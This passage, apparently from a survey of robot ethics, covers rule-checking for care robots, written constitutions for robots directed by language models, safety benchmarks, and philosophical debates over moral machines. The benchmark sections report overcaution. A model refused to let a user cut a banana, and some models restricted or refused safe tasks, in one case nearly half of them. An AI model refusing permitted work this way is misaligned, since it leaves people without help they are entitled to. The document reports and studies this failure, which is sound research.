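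One tool compares rules in pairs, taking timing into account. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule then requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4, so the tool reports a conflict. It also reports redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. For example, a rule to call within 10 minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant because the smoke rule already requires an earlier call.

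Another tool checks whether the rules together stop the robot from doing its job. It found that the fall rule was too restrictive, because the robot could never call help for an unconscious person, who can't assent. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception so that it applies only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to find out, such as asking whether she is okay.

Their repair for the fire conflict is less convincing. They shorten the ban on calling to one minute, so the robot can wait for the ban to end and still meet the two-minute deadline. This removes the contradiction, but the user's refusal of help with a fall can still delay a call about a fire. And once the minute is over, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling about the fall against her wishes. A separate exception for smoke alarms would avoid both problems.

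In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of conflict between rules. A conflict is *vacuous* if a rule can never apply without breaking another, and *situational* if it breaks the other only in some circumstances. In their example of a situational conflict, a high-risk patient asks a monitoring system to stop tracking his vital signs and doesn't consent to it contacting anyone. One rule requires the system to notify his caregiver, and another forbids it.

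This is very close to the refused-dose example. Silva Junior and colleagues would have stakeholders negotiate a solution, but they treat safety as a fixed constraint and privacy and autonomy as open to trade-offs. If "safety" includes the patient's own health, treating it as fixed already largely settles the case in favour of notifying.

### Enforcing the rules in a rehabilitation centre

De Sanctis and colleagues built an ethical layer that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is running. The layer reads current conditions from the robot's sensors, works out which rules apply and sends the required actions to the robot's controller, which carries them out before anything it had planned. Staff can change the rules without reprogramming the rest of the robot.

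The team wrote nine rules for a humanoid that guides diabetes patients through exercises and meals, then interviewed four experts about them. The experts generally found the rules correct. The team had attributed the refusal to share a patient's data without consent to respect for autonomy, but one expert objected that it reflects a legal requirement. Two others disagreed with that expert, but the team accepted the objection. Another expert noted that sharing data affects both the patient and the person asking for it, so the team should specify whom each principle protects. The experts' comments also led the team to add a rule for patients who complain of being tired.

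All four reviewers were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, so the review included no nurses or patients, and probably nobody who doubted the method.

The final rules also appear to contain a mistake. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. As printed, the robot can ask only if it has already asked, so the training session never starts.

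De Sanctis and colleagues tested the layer on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected action every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for this work. It was slower on larger artificial rule sets, where evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The rule sets published so far are small enough that this isn't a problem.

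The test program supplied the conditions directly, so the perfect score doesn't show that the robot can detect them. The expected answers came from the same reading of the rules that the layer uses, so a rule with a reversed condition would still pass. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid, though that prototype couldn't yet handle time limits such as "after one minute".

### Refused medicine

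In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (2025), Townsend, Parnell and colleagues apply the method to an imagined care robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, but preventing harm favours giving him the medicine. They map the choice on a decision ladder, a diagram from psychology that separates automatic reactions and rule-following from reasoning about goals. The robot reacts and follows rules, while people decide in advance which goal comes first.

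In their example, preventing harm comes before autonomy if the medicine is critical, like insulin for a person with diabetes, but autonomy comes first if it isn't, like a vitamin tablet. Urgency then determines how soon the robot acts.

| Medicine | Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High urgency | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
| Critical | Moderate or low urgency | Waits two hours, then gives the medicine and calls support |
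| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Accepts the refusal and counts it |
| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls support and restarts the count |

The printed code differs from these rules. It allows two hours only if the urgency is below medium, so the robot acts within a minute when a medicine has medium urgency. The code also never resets the count of refusals when the patient takes his vitamin, so ten spread over a year would bring in the support team.

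A bigger problem is that under the rule, a patient who refuses a critical medicine can delay the robot but never stop it from giving him the medicine, whether or not he understands the risk. The Andersons' program MedEthEx would accept a fully autonomous refusal even of a life-saving drug, and most doctors would have to do the same. Townsend and colleagues warn that preventing harm shouldn't always outrank autonomy, since the harm may be minor, and they don't claim that the choices in their example are morally correct. They left interviews with patients and health workers to future work, so the ranking is their own illustration.

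In the refused-dose example, a missed dose has a 25% chance of causing serious harm. Someone would have to decide whether that risk makes the medicine critical. If it isn't critical, the robot keeps the resident's secret until his tenth refusal. If it is critical and urgent, the robot calls for help at once, and no exception covers his request for secrecy.

The most useful case is the in-between one, where the medicine is critical but can wait two hours. The robot can remind the resident during that time and call the nurse only if he still refuses. Suppose the delay is harmless, the nurse would be just as persuasive later, and anyone she can't persuade would also have ignored the reminders. Then 60% of residents take the dose without her, the robot reveals the secret in 40% of cases instead of all of them, and the chance of a missed dose is still 10%. This is better than calling her immediately,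 but the calculations in earlier sections left it out because they included only two options.

### Whether the exceptions ever end

The stakeholders may not have found every exception. At night, with the lights off, an undressed user could leave her curtains open without being seen, so the curtain rule needs another "unless". It needs one more for a window that faces a blank wall. The York group accepts that no list will be complete and expects people to keep revising the rules. That seems fine for curtains but is more worrying for falls, where the missing exception for an unconscious person could have led to someone's death.

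De Sanctis and colleagues call a robot's state "ethics-respectful" when no rule requires the robot to act, and they assume that the rules are complete. Without that assumption, a team could make a robot count as more respectful by deleting rules.

Exceptions also depend on what the robot can detect. Suppose 2% of undressed users who ask for open curtains are highly distressed, and that the robot recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of the others for distressed (all invented figures). It would open the curtains correctly for 1.8% of these users and wrongly for 4.9%, so 73% of the openings would be mistakes. Better sensors might help, but a camera that can detect whether a user is undressed also threatens her privacy. Calinescu and colleagues also point out that a person's consent may last for days or weeks while a robot updates its readings many times a second, so someone has to decide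 when the robot should ask again.

Who fills in the exceptions varies by project. ALMI's designers chose its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, whereas researchers wrote and reviewed the rehabilitation rules. If stakeholders can't agree, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot and consider that a good outcome. This is a reasonable safeguard against a bad robot, but it gives little weight to the people who would have benefited from an imperfect one.

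### Many principles and no single theory

Starting from many principles lets people agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. It also makes a rule's drawbacks easier to see, because De Sanctis and colleagues mark each clause with the principles it serves and those it sacrifices. For example, the marks show that waking a patient for lunch benefits his health but somewhat compromises his dignity.

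However, a list of principles doesn't include a ranking, so stakeholders can rank the principles differently from one rule to the next. A conscious person who has fallen can stop ALMI from calling for help, at least for a minute, but a patient who refuses insulin can't stop the York care robot at all, although some of the same researchers worked on both sets of rules. The difference may be justified, perhaps because a missed insulin dose is usually more dangerous than a fall. But neither rule includes that reason, and the checking tools wouldn't report a conflict, because falling and refusing medicine are separate events and a robot can obey both rules. To find the inconsistency, someone has to ask why refusal counts in one case and not in the other.

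## Written constitutions for robots directed by language models

Before a robot can use a SLEEC rule, somebody has to translate "unless" into conditionals. Asimov's laws also need translating. In 2009, roboticists who were asked about programming the laws pointed out that Asimov wrote them in English and replied, "how the heck do you program that?" Bremner's group later programmed a version, but only by replacing "harm" with a distance from danger. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote the 2009 answer and argue that it is out of date because designers can now give a robot rules in ordinary English.

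Language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text that reply to text with more text. Many current ones also accept images. When a language model directs a robot, it takes in a camera image and a person's request and chooses the next task, and other software moves the joints. A designer can give the robot rules by adding them to the text that the model receives. A list of such rules is called a robot constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles.

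AutoRT, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, was an early example. It used a language model to choose tasks for a fleet of robots, and the model criticised its own proposals using a constitution written by people. The safety rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, and the embodiment rules described what the robot's body could do. These rules suit a robot practising on an office table, but a care robot needs subtler ones, because it could not bring anyone a pill if it avoided every task involving people. Whoever writes those subtler rules has to anticipate unusual dangers. Sermanet's group, also at Google DeepMind, had a language model write the rules instead.

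### Checking an instruction

To check an instruction, the researchers give a model the constitution, an image, a short description of the robot's situation and the instruction. They then ask whether the instruction directly violates the constitution. The model answers true or false, gives a reason, cites a rule and suggests a fix.

In one example, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model used in most of the experiments, answered "true" and cited a rule about hazards involving fire or electricity. It suggested turning off the stove before leaving.

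This check is an ethical layer whose rules nobody had to formalise. It can also suggest a different action for the robot to take, whereas Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons could only veto an attack.

### Rules from imagined accidents

Nobody can safely stage thousands of accidents for a robot to learn from, so Sermanet and colleagues generated them from harmless pictures:

1. They took images from videos that robots, or people wearing cameras, had recorded during everyday tasks in homes and offices.
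2. A model suggested a dangerous change to each image, such as putting a chainsaw on the table.
3. An image generator made the change.
4. The first model invented several jobs that a robot might have in the new scene. For each job it wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules to prevent the undesirable ones.

The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The same action can be right in one job and wrong in another. A demolition robot may pick up the chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing away dinner has no reason to.

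The process produces far more rules than anyone could use. To assemble a constitution, a program goes through the list and adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and adding it creates no ethical conflict. Some overlapping rules still get through. In one constitution of about 64 rules, at least four require the robot to report hazards.

Some of the rules are also strange, such as one against touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues note that a healthcare provider might want a rule like this, and they expect people to edit every constitution for the place where the robot will work.

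Sermanet and colleagues give two reasons for having a large model write down dangers it can already identify, such as chainsaws. A smaller, faster model on the robot may contain less of this knowledge, and people can read and change a text. Both reasons are fair, but the text will still have no rule for a danger that the larger model fails to identify.

### Amending Asimov's First Law

A language model can also look for exceptions, which stakeholders do in the York method. It invents a situation in which a rule fails, writes an amendment for that situation, and repeats this until it finds no more problems.

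Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If a patient will die without surgery, the law seems to forbid both operating, which means cutting him open, and not operating. A robot that applied the ban on injury strictly would let him die. The amendment adds an exception based on minimising harm, which lets the robot operate.

This exception permits surgery, but if harm is measured only by the number of deaths, it also permits killing one healthy patient for his organs to save five people, as in the Transplant case. Another round of amendments might rule this out. An exception for patients who consent would have permitted ordinary surgery but not Transplant, although it would need a further exception for people who arrive at the hospital unconscious. Sermanet and colleagues warn that a general goal such as maximising the benefit to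 humanity could harm individuals unnecessarily.

After ten rounds, the rules tend to become general and wordy. One constitution began as a single instruction to do what you think you should do, and ended up instructing the robot to choose the action that "best balances all duties and potential consequences". This is close to Ross's advice for conflicts between prima facie duties, which also doesn't specify how much weight each consideration should get.

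### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues built a set of test questions, the ASIMOV Benchmark, to compare constitutions. Some questions come from the altered images and others from dilemmas, including ones the amendment process produced.

A third group comes from injury reports that about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments send to a national database. The reports are brief; one describes a 32-year-old man who stepped on a nail. Gemini turned reports from 2023, which covered 338,265 cases, into scenes with actions that would make an injury more or less likely. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget to use the guard.

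People supplied 1,140 labels marking instructions as desirable or undesirable: 789 for the altered images, 163 for the injuries and 188 for the dilemmas. A model's score is the percentage of its verdicts that match the labels.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the main model tested, drafted the labels for the altered images, and people then checked and corrected them. If they saw Gemini's answers first, those answers may have influenced them and so favored Gemini in the tests. However, without a constitution, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.6% on the injury questions and Gemini scored 89.7%, so any advantage for Gemini there was probably small.

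A bigger limitation is that people can often judge the instructions for the altered images without looking at the picture. Sermanet and colleagues made a separate set by hand in which the picture matters, with instructions such as "place finger under this", but none of the 1,140 labels belongs to that set. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect visible danger.

### What the scores measure

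The model answered the questions twice under each constitution, once in an ordinary mode and once in a reversed mode. In the reversed mode, the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey the constitution strictly. This is meant to show how much of the guidance comes from the constitution's text and how much from the model. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

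| Constitution | Characters | Ordinary | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| "There are no rules to follow" | 30 | 64.8% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Do what a good person would do, one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
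| The same 32 rules, five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is 25.7 points higher than the average without a constitution. But almost all of this difference comes from the reversed mode, where the gain is 47.3 points. That comparison is lopsided, because the only instruction a model without a constitution has to follow is to reverse its judgements. In the ordinary mode, which is closer to how a robot would normally work, the gain is only 4.1 points.

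Even that may be partly luck. With 1,140 labels, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 2 points. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so the top one probably did somewhat better than it would on new questions. They also asked the model without a constitution a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, which they acknowledge put it at a disadvantage.

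Amending the 32 rules from images raised their average from 68.7% to 80.6%. Before the amendments, these rules did worse than no constitution in the ordinary mode (79.1% against 83.6%). The average for Asimov's laws instead fell after amendment, from 75.1% to 67.7%, with a drop of 11.1 points in the reversed mode but only 3.6 in the ordinary mode. Perhaps an instruction to minimise harm leaves more to the model's judgement than a flat ban does.

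Longer constitutions generally do better in the reversed mode. Sermanet and colleagues suggest this is because specific rules need less interpretation. A model can detect that a robot has left a fenced area without a concept of what is good. But the constitution with the best average score has about 50,000 words, which would take a person more than three hours to read. This weakens the argument that people can easily inspect a written constitution. The amended science-fiction rules seem a better choice, because they score only two points lower and are about one twenty-fourth as long.

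### The model's own judgement

The second row of the table shows how much the model adds to the text. A constitution with no rules cannot be violated, so a model that applied it literally would answer "no violation" to every question and get the same score in both modes. But the scores differ by 27 points, so the model must have used its own idea of good and bad, although the question was only about the constitution.

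A text that tells the robot to do what a good person would do, with one round of amendments, scored highest in the ordinary mode, at 88.8%. "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, higher than Asimov's laws did. These texts contain very little information, but they work because the model learned in training what people usually mean by "good" and "harm".

Specific rules need interpretation too. In a live demonstration, the model watched a tabletop through a user's camera and checked the user's spoken or written instructions against a constitution. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. But another time it refused to let the user cut a banana, which it classified as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the refusal over the banana a failure of common sense, but treat the objection over the egg as a moral judgement on which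 people disagree.

A written constitution therefore leaves more to interpretation than the earlier systems do. In Horty's logic, for example, somebody writes down which reason has priority, and anyone can follow the steps to the conclusion. A constitution names values such as safety, privacy and consent, but the model usually has to decide what they mean and how much each one matters. The model does give a reason and cite a rule, which helps people find mistakes like the banana, but this doesn't prove that the rule determined the verdict. People can also manipulate language models, so Sermanet and colleagues recommend putting the checker in a separate, protected part of the robot.

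The score also measures agreement with opinion. Suppose 60 out of 100 people consider an instruction desirable and the label follows the majority. A model that agrees with the 60 gets full marks, but the vote doesn't show that the other 40 are wrong. Sermanet and colleagues accept that desirability is subjective and want the voters to represent the people a particular robot will affect. This is sensible for questions like whether a robot should knock before entering, but less so where a minority needs protection from the majority, as residents might if only the staff voted.

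### From verdicts to actions

Judging one instruction is easier than acting well for an hour. If a robot judged each of ten steps correctly 87.7% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right only 27% of the time. Most steps in a household task are easier than the benchmark's questions, so a real robot should do better, but it also has to notice when the situation changes and decide how to respond.

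Google DeepMind's robots have become much more capable since the 2025 tests. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a model that controls a robot's movements directly from images and words, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) paired such a model with one specialised for reasoning about the physical world. In July 2026, the company released Gemini Robotics 2. Its reasoning model, ER 2, plans a task and sends each step to other software through a "tool call", such as a request to the movement model to pick up a cup.

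A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came with it and tests how the reasoning model handles these requests. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the benchmark measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are closer to what a working robot needs than the ability to judge a sentence true or false.

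Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stops a humanoid robot when someone comes close and resumes work only when the area is clear. In tests of whether it can follow its own progress, ER 2 matched video frames to the correct one of five task stages 57.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It also identified key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A care robot would need both skills to tell whether a resident has swallowed his pill.

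Google DeepMind does not present any of this as a guarantee. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier 1.5 models, describes stopping near people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card for the new model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. That presumably rules out a robot that hands out medicine.

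*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) is a more detailed, independent test of current models. It contains 1,632 tasks, some with a single image and others with a series of images from a task in progress. The model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with safeguards, ask a question or refuse. In a longer task, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. To pass, it has to choose the right response, identify any danger and propose a workable next step.

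Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones. On single images it chose the right kind of response 72.6% of the time. When three experts labelled a sample of those tasks without seeing the answers, their majority vote matched the reference 94% of the time. On longer tasks that called for safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to propose adequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk. The standard was fairly lenient, since a model could pass by naming half of the safeguards in the reference answer.

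The most common failure has shifted from accepting hazardous instructions to excessive caution. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark on which models directing simulated household robots rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In the newer test, Claude Opus 5.5 never simply went ahead with a harmful request. Its main fault was that it restricted or refused 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out as given.

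Training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples. On the longer tasks, its rate of going ahead with harmful requests fell from 78.5% to zero, but its rate of unnecessary caution rose from 10.5% to 71.9%. A robot that asks for help with most safe tasks may be harmless, but its owners will probably start ignoring its requests.

### The refused dose under two rules

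One of the constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated from images contains two rules that bear on the refused dose. Rule 56 requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", and Rule 61 requires it to "always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans".

The resident has not consented to the call, so rule 56 counts against notifying the nurse. Read literally, the rule also counts against reminding him later, because a reminder is an action too. Asking for his consent would also be an action he hasn't consented to. A sensible model would ignore this reading, but it would be relying on its own judgement.

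Rule 61 seems to favour notifying the nurse, which has the lower expected harm. But the rule covers well-being as well as safety, and the man's well-being could include his trust in the robot and his control over his own medicine. The model has to weigh these when it interprets "well-being", though it need not give them explicit numbers.

The word "always" suggests that rule 61 has priority, but the constitution has no method for ranking its rules. The checker might find that notifying the nurse violates rule 56 and that reminding the man violates rule 61. It would then reject both, leaving the acceptable region empty. The suggested fix could help, for example by having the robot explain what missing the dose might do and ask the man whether it may call the nurse. If he still refuses, the conflict returns. ASIMOV-Agentic rewards a robot for asking a person for help when it is uncertain, but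 that doesn't resolve the conflict if the only person available is the nurse.

A constitution from the science-fiction set has a similar conflict, with more precise wording. One rule prohibits withholding information from human experts, especially if it is critical to a patient's care. Another prohibits making decisions for people "without their input or consent". The "or" would let a robot count the man's objection as his input and call the nurse anyway. Changing "or" to "and" would make his consent necessary.

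The care home could also write a rule for this situation: "Keep a refusal private if the resident understands the risk and serious harm is unlikely." Staff and residents could read and debate the rule before the robot arrives. The model would still have to judge whether the resident understands the risk and whether a 10% chance of serious harm counts as unlikely.

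## Whether robots should follow the same rules as people

Kant and Ross wrote about what people owe one another. Engineers who borrow their theories mostly assume that a robot should do whatever a person in its place should do. But a robot may have no duties at all, even if it behaves exactly like a nurse who fulfils a duty to keep a resident's secret.

### Duties that bind only agents

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves discuss this in a chapter called "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing". According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review of the book it appears in, they argue that robots aren't really moral agents and that a robot ethics ought therefore to be consequentialist. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

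1. Duties such as the duty not to kill an innocent person bind only moral agents.
2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. So a robot that kills one person to save five breaks no duty.
4. What the robot does still has better or worse results, just as the path of an avalanche does.
5. So the right standard for a robot's behaviour is how good the results are.

In other work with Bradley Strawser, Purves and Jenkins admit that asking what a driverless car should do may sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. They suggest two clearer questions, which are which movement of the car would have the better outcome and what its programmers should have designed it to do. The argument above is an answer only to the first question.

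In the Transplant case, the answer for the robot differs from the answer for the person who deploys it. Suppose a hospital buys a surgical robot that kills a healthy patient and gives his organs to five others. The robot has broken no duty, but the director who bought it for this purpose is a moral agent and has arranged a killing. Talbot and his colleagues accept the general point that even if robots ought to be consequentialist, it doesn't follow that people may build them.

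A designer has one excuse that a surgeon lacks, because she chooses the rule before anyone knows who the victim will be. Suppose a robot can sacrifice one person to save five, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one. Each has a 5/6 chance of dying if the robot never sacrifices anyone and a 1/6 chance if it always does, so all six have a reason to prefer the robot that does. This argument has some force for cars. But the odds are the same for the hospital's robot, and hardly anyone would accept that robot because it lowered their risk, so not knowing who the victim will be can't be enough of an excuse.

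Other duties also apply through the people responsible for the robot. The care robot may be incapable of promising, but if it tells the resident that it will keep his refusal private, the care home has let him rely on that assurance. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic*, Asaro distinguishes the ethics built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat robots, and he recommends addressing all three together. Ron Chrisley takes a similar middle position in *Against Ethical Robots*, a Stanford HAI talk, arguing that AI calls for new ethical principles, but not because AI systems are moral agents.

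### Permissions that a robot may not need

People have moral permissions as well as duties, and the permissions are harder to transfer to a robot. In an example from *Feats without Heroes* (2016), a child runs in front of a car that can't stop in time, while a robot is repairing the road nearby. A human worker who threw herself in front of the car would be a hero, but nobody could demand it of her, because she has a life and perhaps a family who depend on her. The robot has neither, so blocking the car may simply be the right action for it. It could even remove one of its limbs to use as a tool.

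The paper writes norms in a form that allows for this:

C → {¬}{O, P}{α, σ}

A norm has the form "In context C, it is (or is not) obligatory or permitted to do action α, or to bring about or preserve state σ." The norm "Keep the child safe" concerns a state, so a person and a robot can both follow it, though by very different means.

Being a robot doesn't settle every conflict, though. In another of the paper's examples, a care-home resident is writhing in pain and asks for his painkiller a few hours early. The doctor has told the robot that an early dose would do no harm, but she hasn't authorised one, and she is away for two hours. A norm about states favours relieving his pain, and a norm about actions forbids giving out medicine without a doctor's consent. A nurse would face the same conflict. (Phoning another doctor would probably be better than either option.)

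Even without a life of its own, the robot isn't free to destroy itself. If it wrecks itself to save a stranger, the resident it cares for may have nobody to help him to bed. The reasons for caution are then other people's interests, and a designer can include these in the robot's rules without treating it as if it feared death.

### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a different objection, which they direct at autonomous weapons. John Danaher sets it out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

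1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Prominent philosophers support the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that a feature's moral weight changes with context. He holds that good moral judgement doesn't consist in applying general principles at all.

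In the refused-dose example, the resident's request for secrecy normally counts in favour of silence. But if he wants secrecy because he is selling his pills to another resident, the same request may count in favour of telling the nurse. A program that gives the request a fixed weight in favour of silence can let other considerations outweigh it, but can't make it count in favour of telling. The programmer could score each combination of features separately, but 20 yes-or-no features already have about a million combinations, and a particularist would deny that any list of features is complete.

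Horty's default rules work better, because an exception can cancel a reason or reverse it, but somebody still has to think of the exception. Particularism therefore mainly threatens rules that people write in advance, such as the York group's curtain rule. Philosophers who reject particularism often accept a milder claim, that moral principles exist but applying them takes judgement. Kantians should probably accept at least this milder claim, since it is difficult to choose the right description of a maxim.

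The first premise is weaker. Danaher replies that a machine can learn from a large set of sample cases, so the programmer supplies a learning method rather than moral principles. He adds that engineers might one day copy a human brain in a computer. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, make a similar point about the board game Go, which programs mastered even though people struggle to state explicit rules for expert play. Language models are more direct evidence, since Gemini could tell good instructions from bad ones even under the constitution with no rules.

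Purves and his colleagues claim that their objection holds for every future machine, which seems far too strong given this evidence. But particularism is still a problem for a program that learns from cases, because the program relies on new cases resembling the old ones in the ways that matter, and if Dancy is right, one unfamiliar detail can reverse the verdict. People have this problem too, but with a robot it also affects testing, because model checking needs a written property to prove. If nobody can write one down, testers have to compare the robot's verdicts with people's, case by case. So if morality can't be codified, that may be less of an obstacle to building a robot with good judgement than to showing that its judgement is good.

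### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose a machine did reach the right verdict every time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would still object to letting it decide whom to kill:

1. Whoever makes a decision to kill in war should act for the right moral reasons.
2. Acting for a reason involves an attitude, such as taking a fact to count in favour of the action.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines make these decisions, however accurate they are.

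They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every law of war but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, even if it behaved well.

The authors allow that good enough results could outweigh this objection. They grant that a machine might make fewer factual mistakes, such as misidentifying a target, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher imagines a human soldier who chooses a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, insisting on the soldier would mean 150 more wrongful attacks. That is a lot of additional harm to accept for the sake of better motives, which would not benefit the victims.

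Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, points out that soldiers don't necessarily act ideally either, and argues that deploying certain autonomous weapons is morally preferable. Comparing the weapons with real soldiers seems fair, because a general has to choose between a machine and the soldiers he actually has, some of whom are frightened or vengeful.

The objection was aimed at weapons, but it may have more force in a care home. A passenger has little reason to care why a car stopped for a pedestrian. But a resident may want a carer to keep his secret out of respect for him. If the home replaced its nurses with robots, he would lose that respect even if the robots never revealed a secret. This is a good reason to keep the nurses, but hardly a reason to bar robots from tasks such as carrying pills.

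### Keeping robots out of moral decisions

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think engineers should stop trying to build robots that reason about ethics. They call for a moratorium on selling any robot that supposedly can. Amanda Sharkey also prefers "safe" to "ethical" as an aim, and would keep robots out of roles that need moral understanding. She includes some humble ones, since even a robot bartender would have to decide when to stop serving someone.

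Their case rests on a distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works with vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack, and the operator decides what to do. The argument is roughly:

1. Robots can be useful in morally charged situations without making moral decisions.
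2. Safety features, limits on where robots work, and human decision-makers can deal with the dangers.
3. Calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.
4. So nobody should sell such robots without a better reason than anyone has yet given.

Formosa and Ryan answer each of the objections in turn.

| Reason for building moral machines | van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Formosa and Ryan |
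|---|---|---|
| Robots will inevitably enter morally charged situations | A heart monitor is in one too, and decides nothing | Some robots there have no time to ask a person |
| They would harm people less | Guards and sensors already prevent harm | Safety features can't choose between two people's safety |
| Nobody can predict what complex robots will do | Restrict where they work | Restricting driverless cars leaves more people at the mercy of human drivers |
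| The public would trust them | People can't be expected to trust unpredictable machines | Trust depends on the design and use, and moral reasoning might even reduce it |
| They could refuse immoral orders | It is often unclear which orders are immoral | A machine that can't consider the question does no better |
| They would reason better than people | This assumes that there are moral truths and that people can know them | A car could weigh moral considerations in a moment when a driver only reacts |
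| Building them teaches us about morality | People don't reason by ethical theories | The attempt can reveal principles that experts use without stating them |

The reply about time is the most convincing. A car in an emergency can't consult anyone, so its designers have to give it some way of choosing. Robbins has since suggested avoiding the problem by "enveloping" machines, as a dishwasher does by washing dishes inside a closed box. For cars, that would mean zones with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan respond that a car could still break down in front of another inside a zone, and that people outside the zones would lose the safety benefits of driverless cars.

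The reply about learning from machines is weaker. Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, a program whose makers say it discovered a new principle of medical ethics. But the four verdicts it was trained on also fit a different principle, so the one it produced came partly from the program itself.

The argument over immoral orders depends on how much the machine can find out. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking and needs to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. Formosa and Ryan ask whether this car is better than one that can consider her situation. The second car is better if it can tell that she is in danger. If it has only a breath sample, moral reasoning won't help her, but an override button might.

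Formosa and Ryan also use refused medicine as an example. They say a robot designed only for safety might try to make sure a patient always takes his medicine, whatever he wants. Such a robot would be a bad carer, but an alternative robot wouldn't have to weigh his autonomy. The care home could tell every resident on arrival that the robot reports all missed doses. The robot would then have no moral decision to make, and nobody would confide in it by mistake. However, some residents would hide their pills, and a man who skipped a vitamin tablet couldn't keep that harmless secret.

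Part of this dispute is about labels. Formosa and Ryan would count a car as a simple moral machine if it swerved towards the fewest pedestrians to maximise happiness. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call it a safe car with a crude collision rule. The label matters for responsibility, because people who think a robot made a moral choice may blame it instead of its maker. Formosa and Ryan propose making owners or manufacturers legally responsible for their robots, much as dog owners are for dogs they can't fully control. This would compensate victims, although some would also want a particular person punished.

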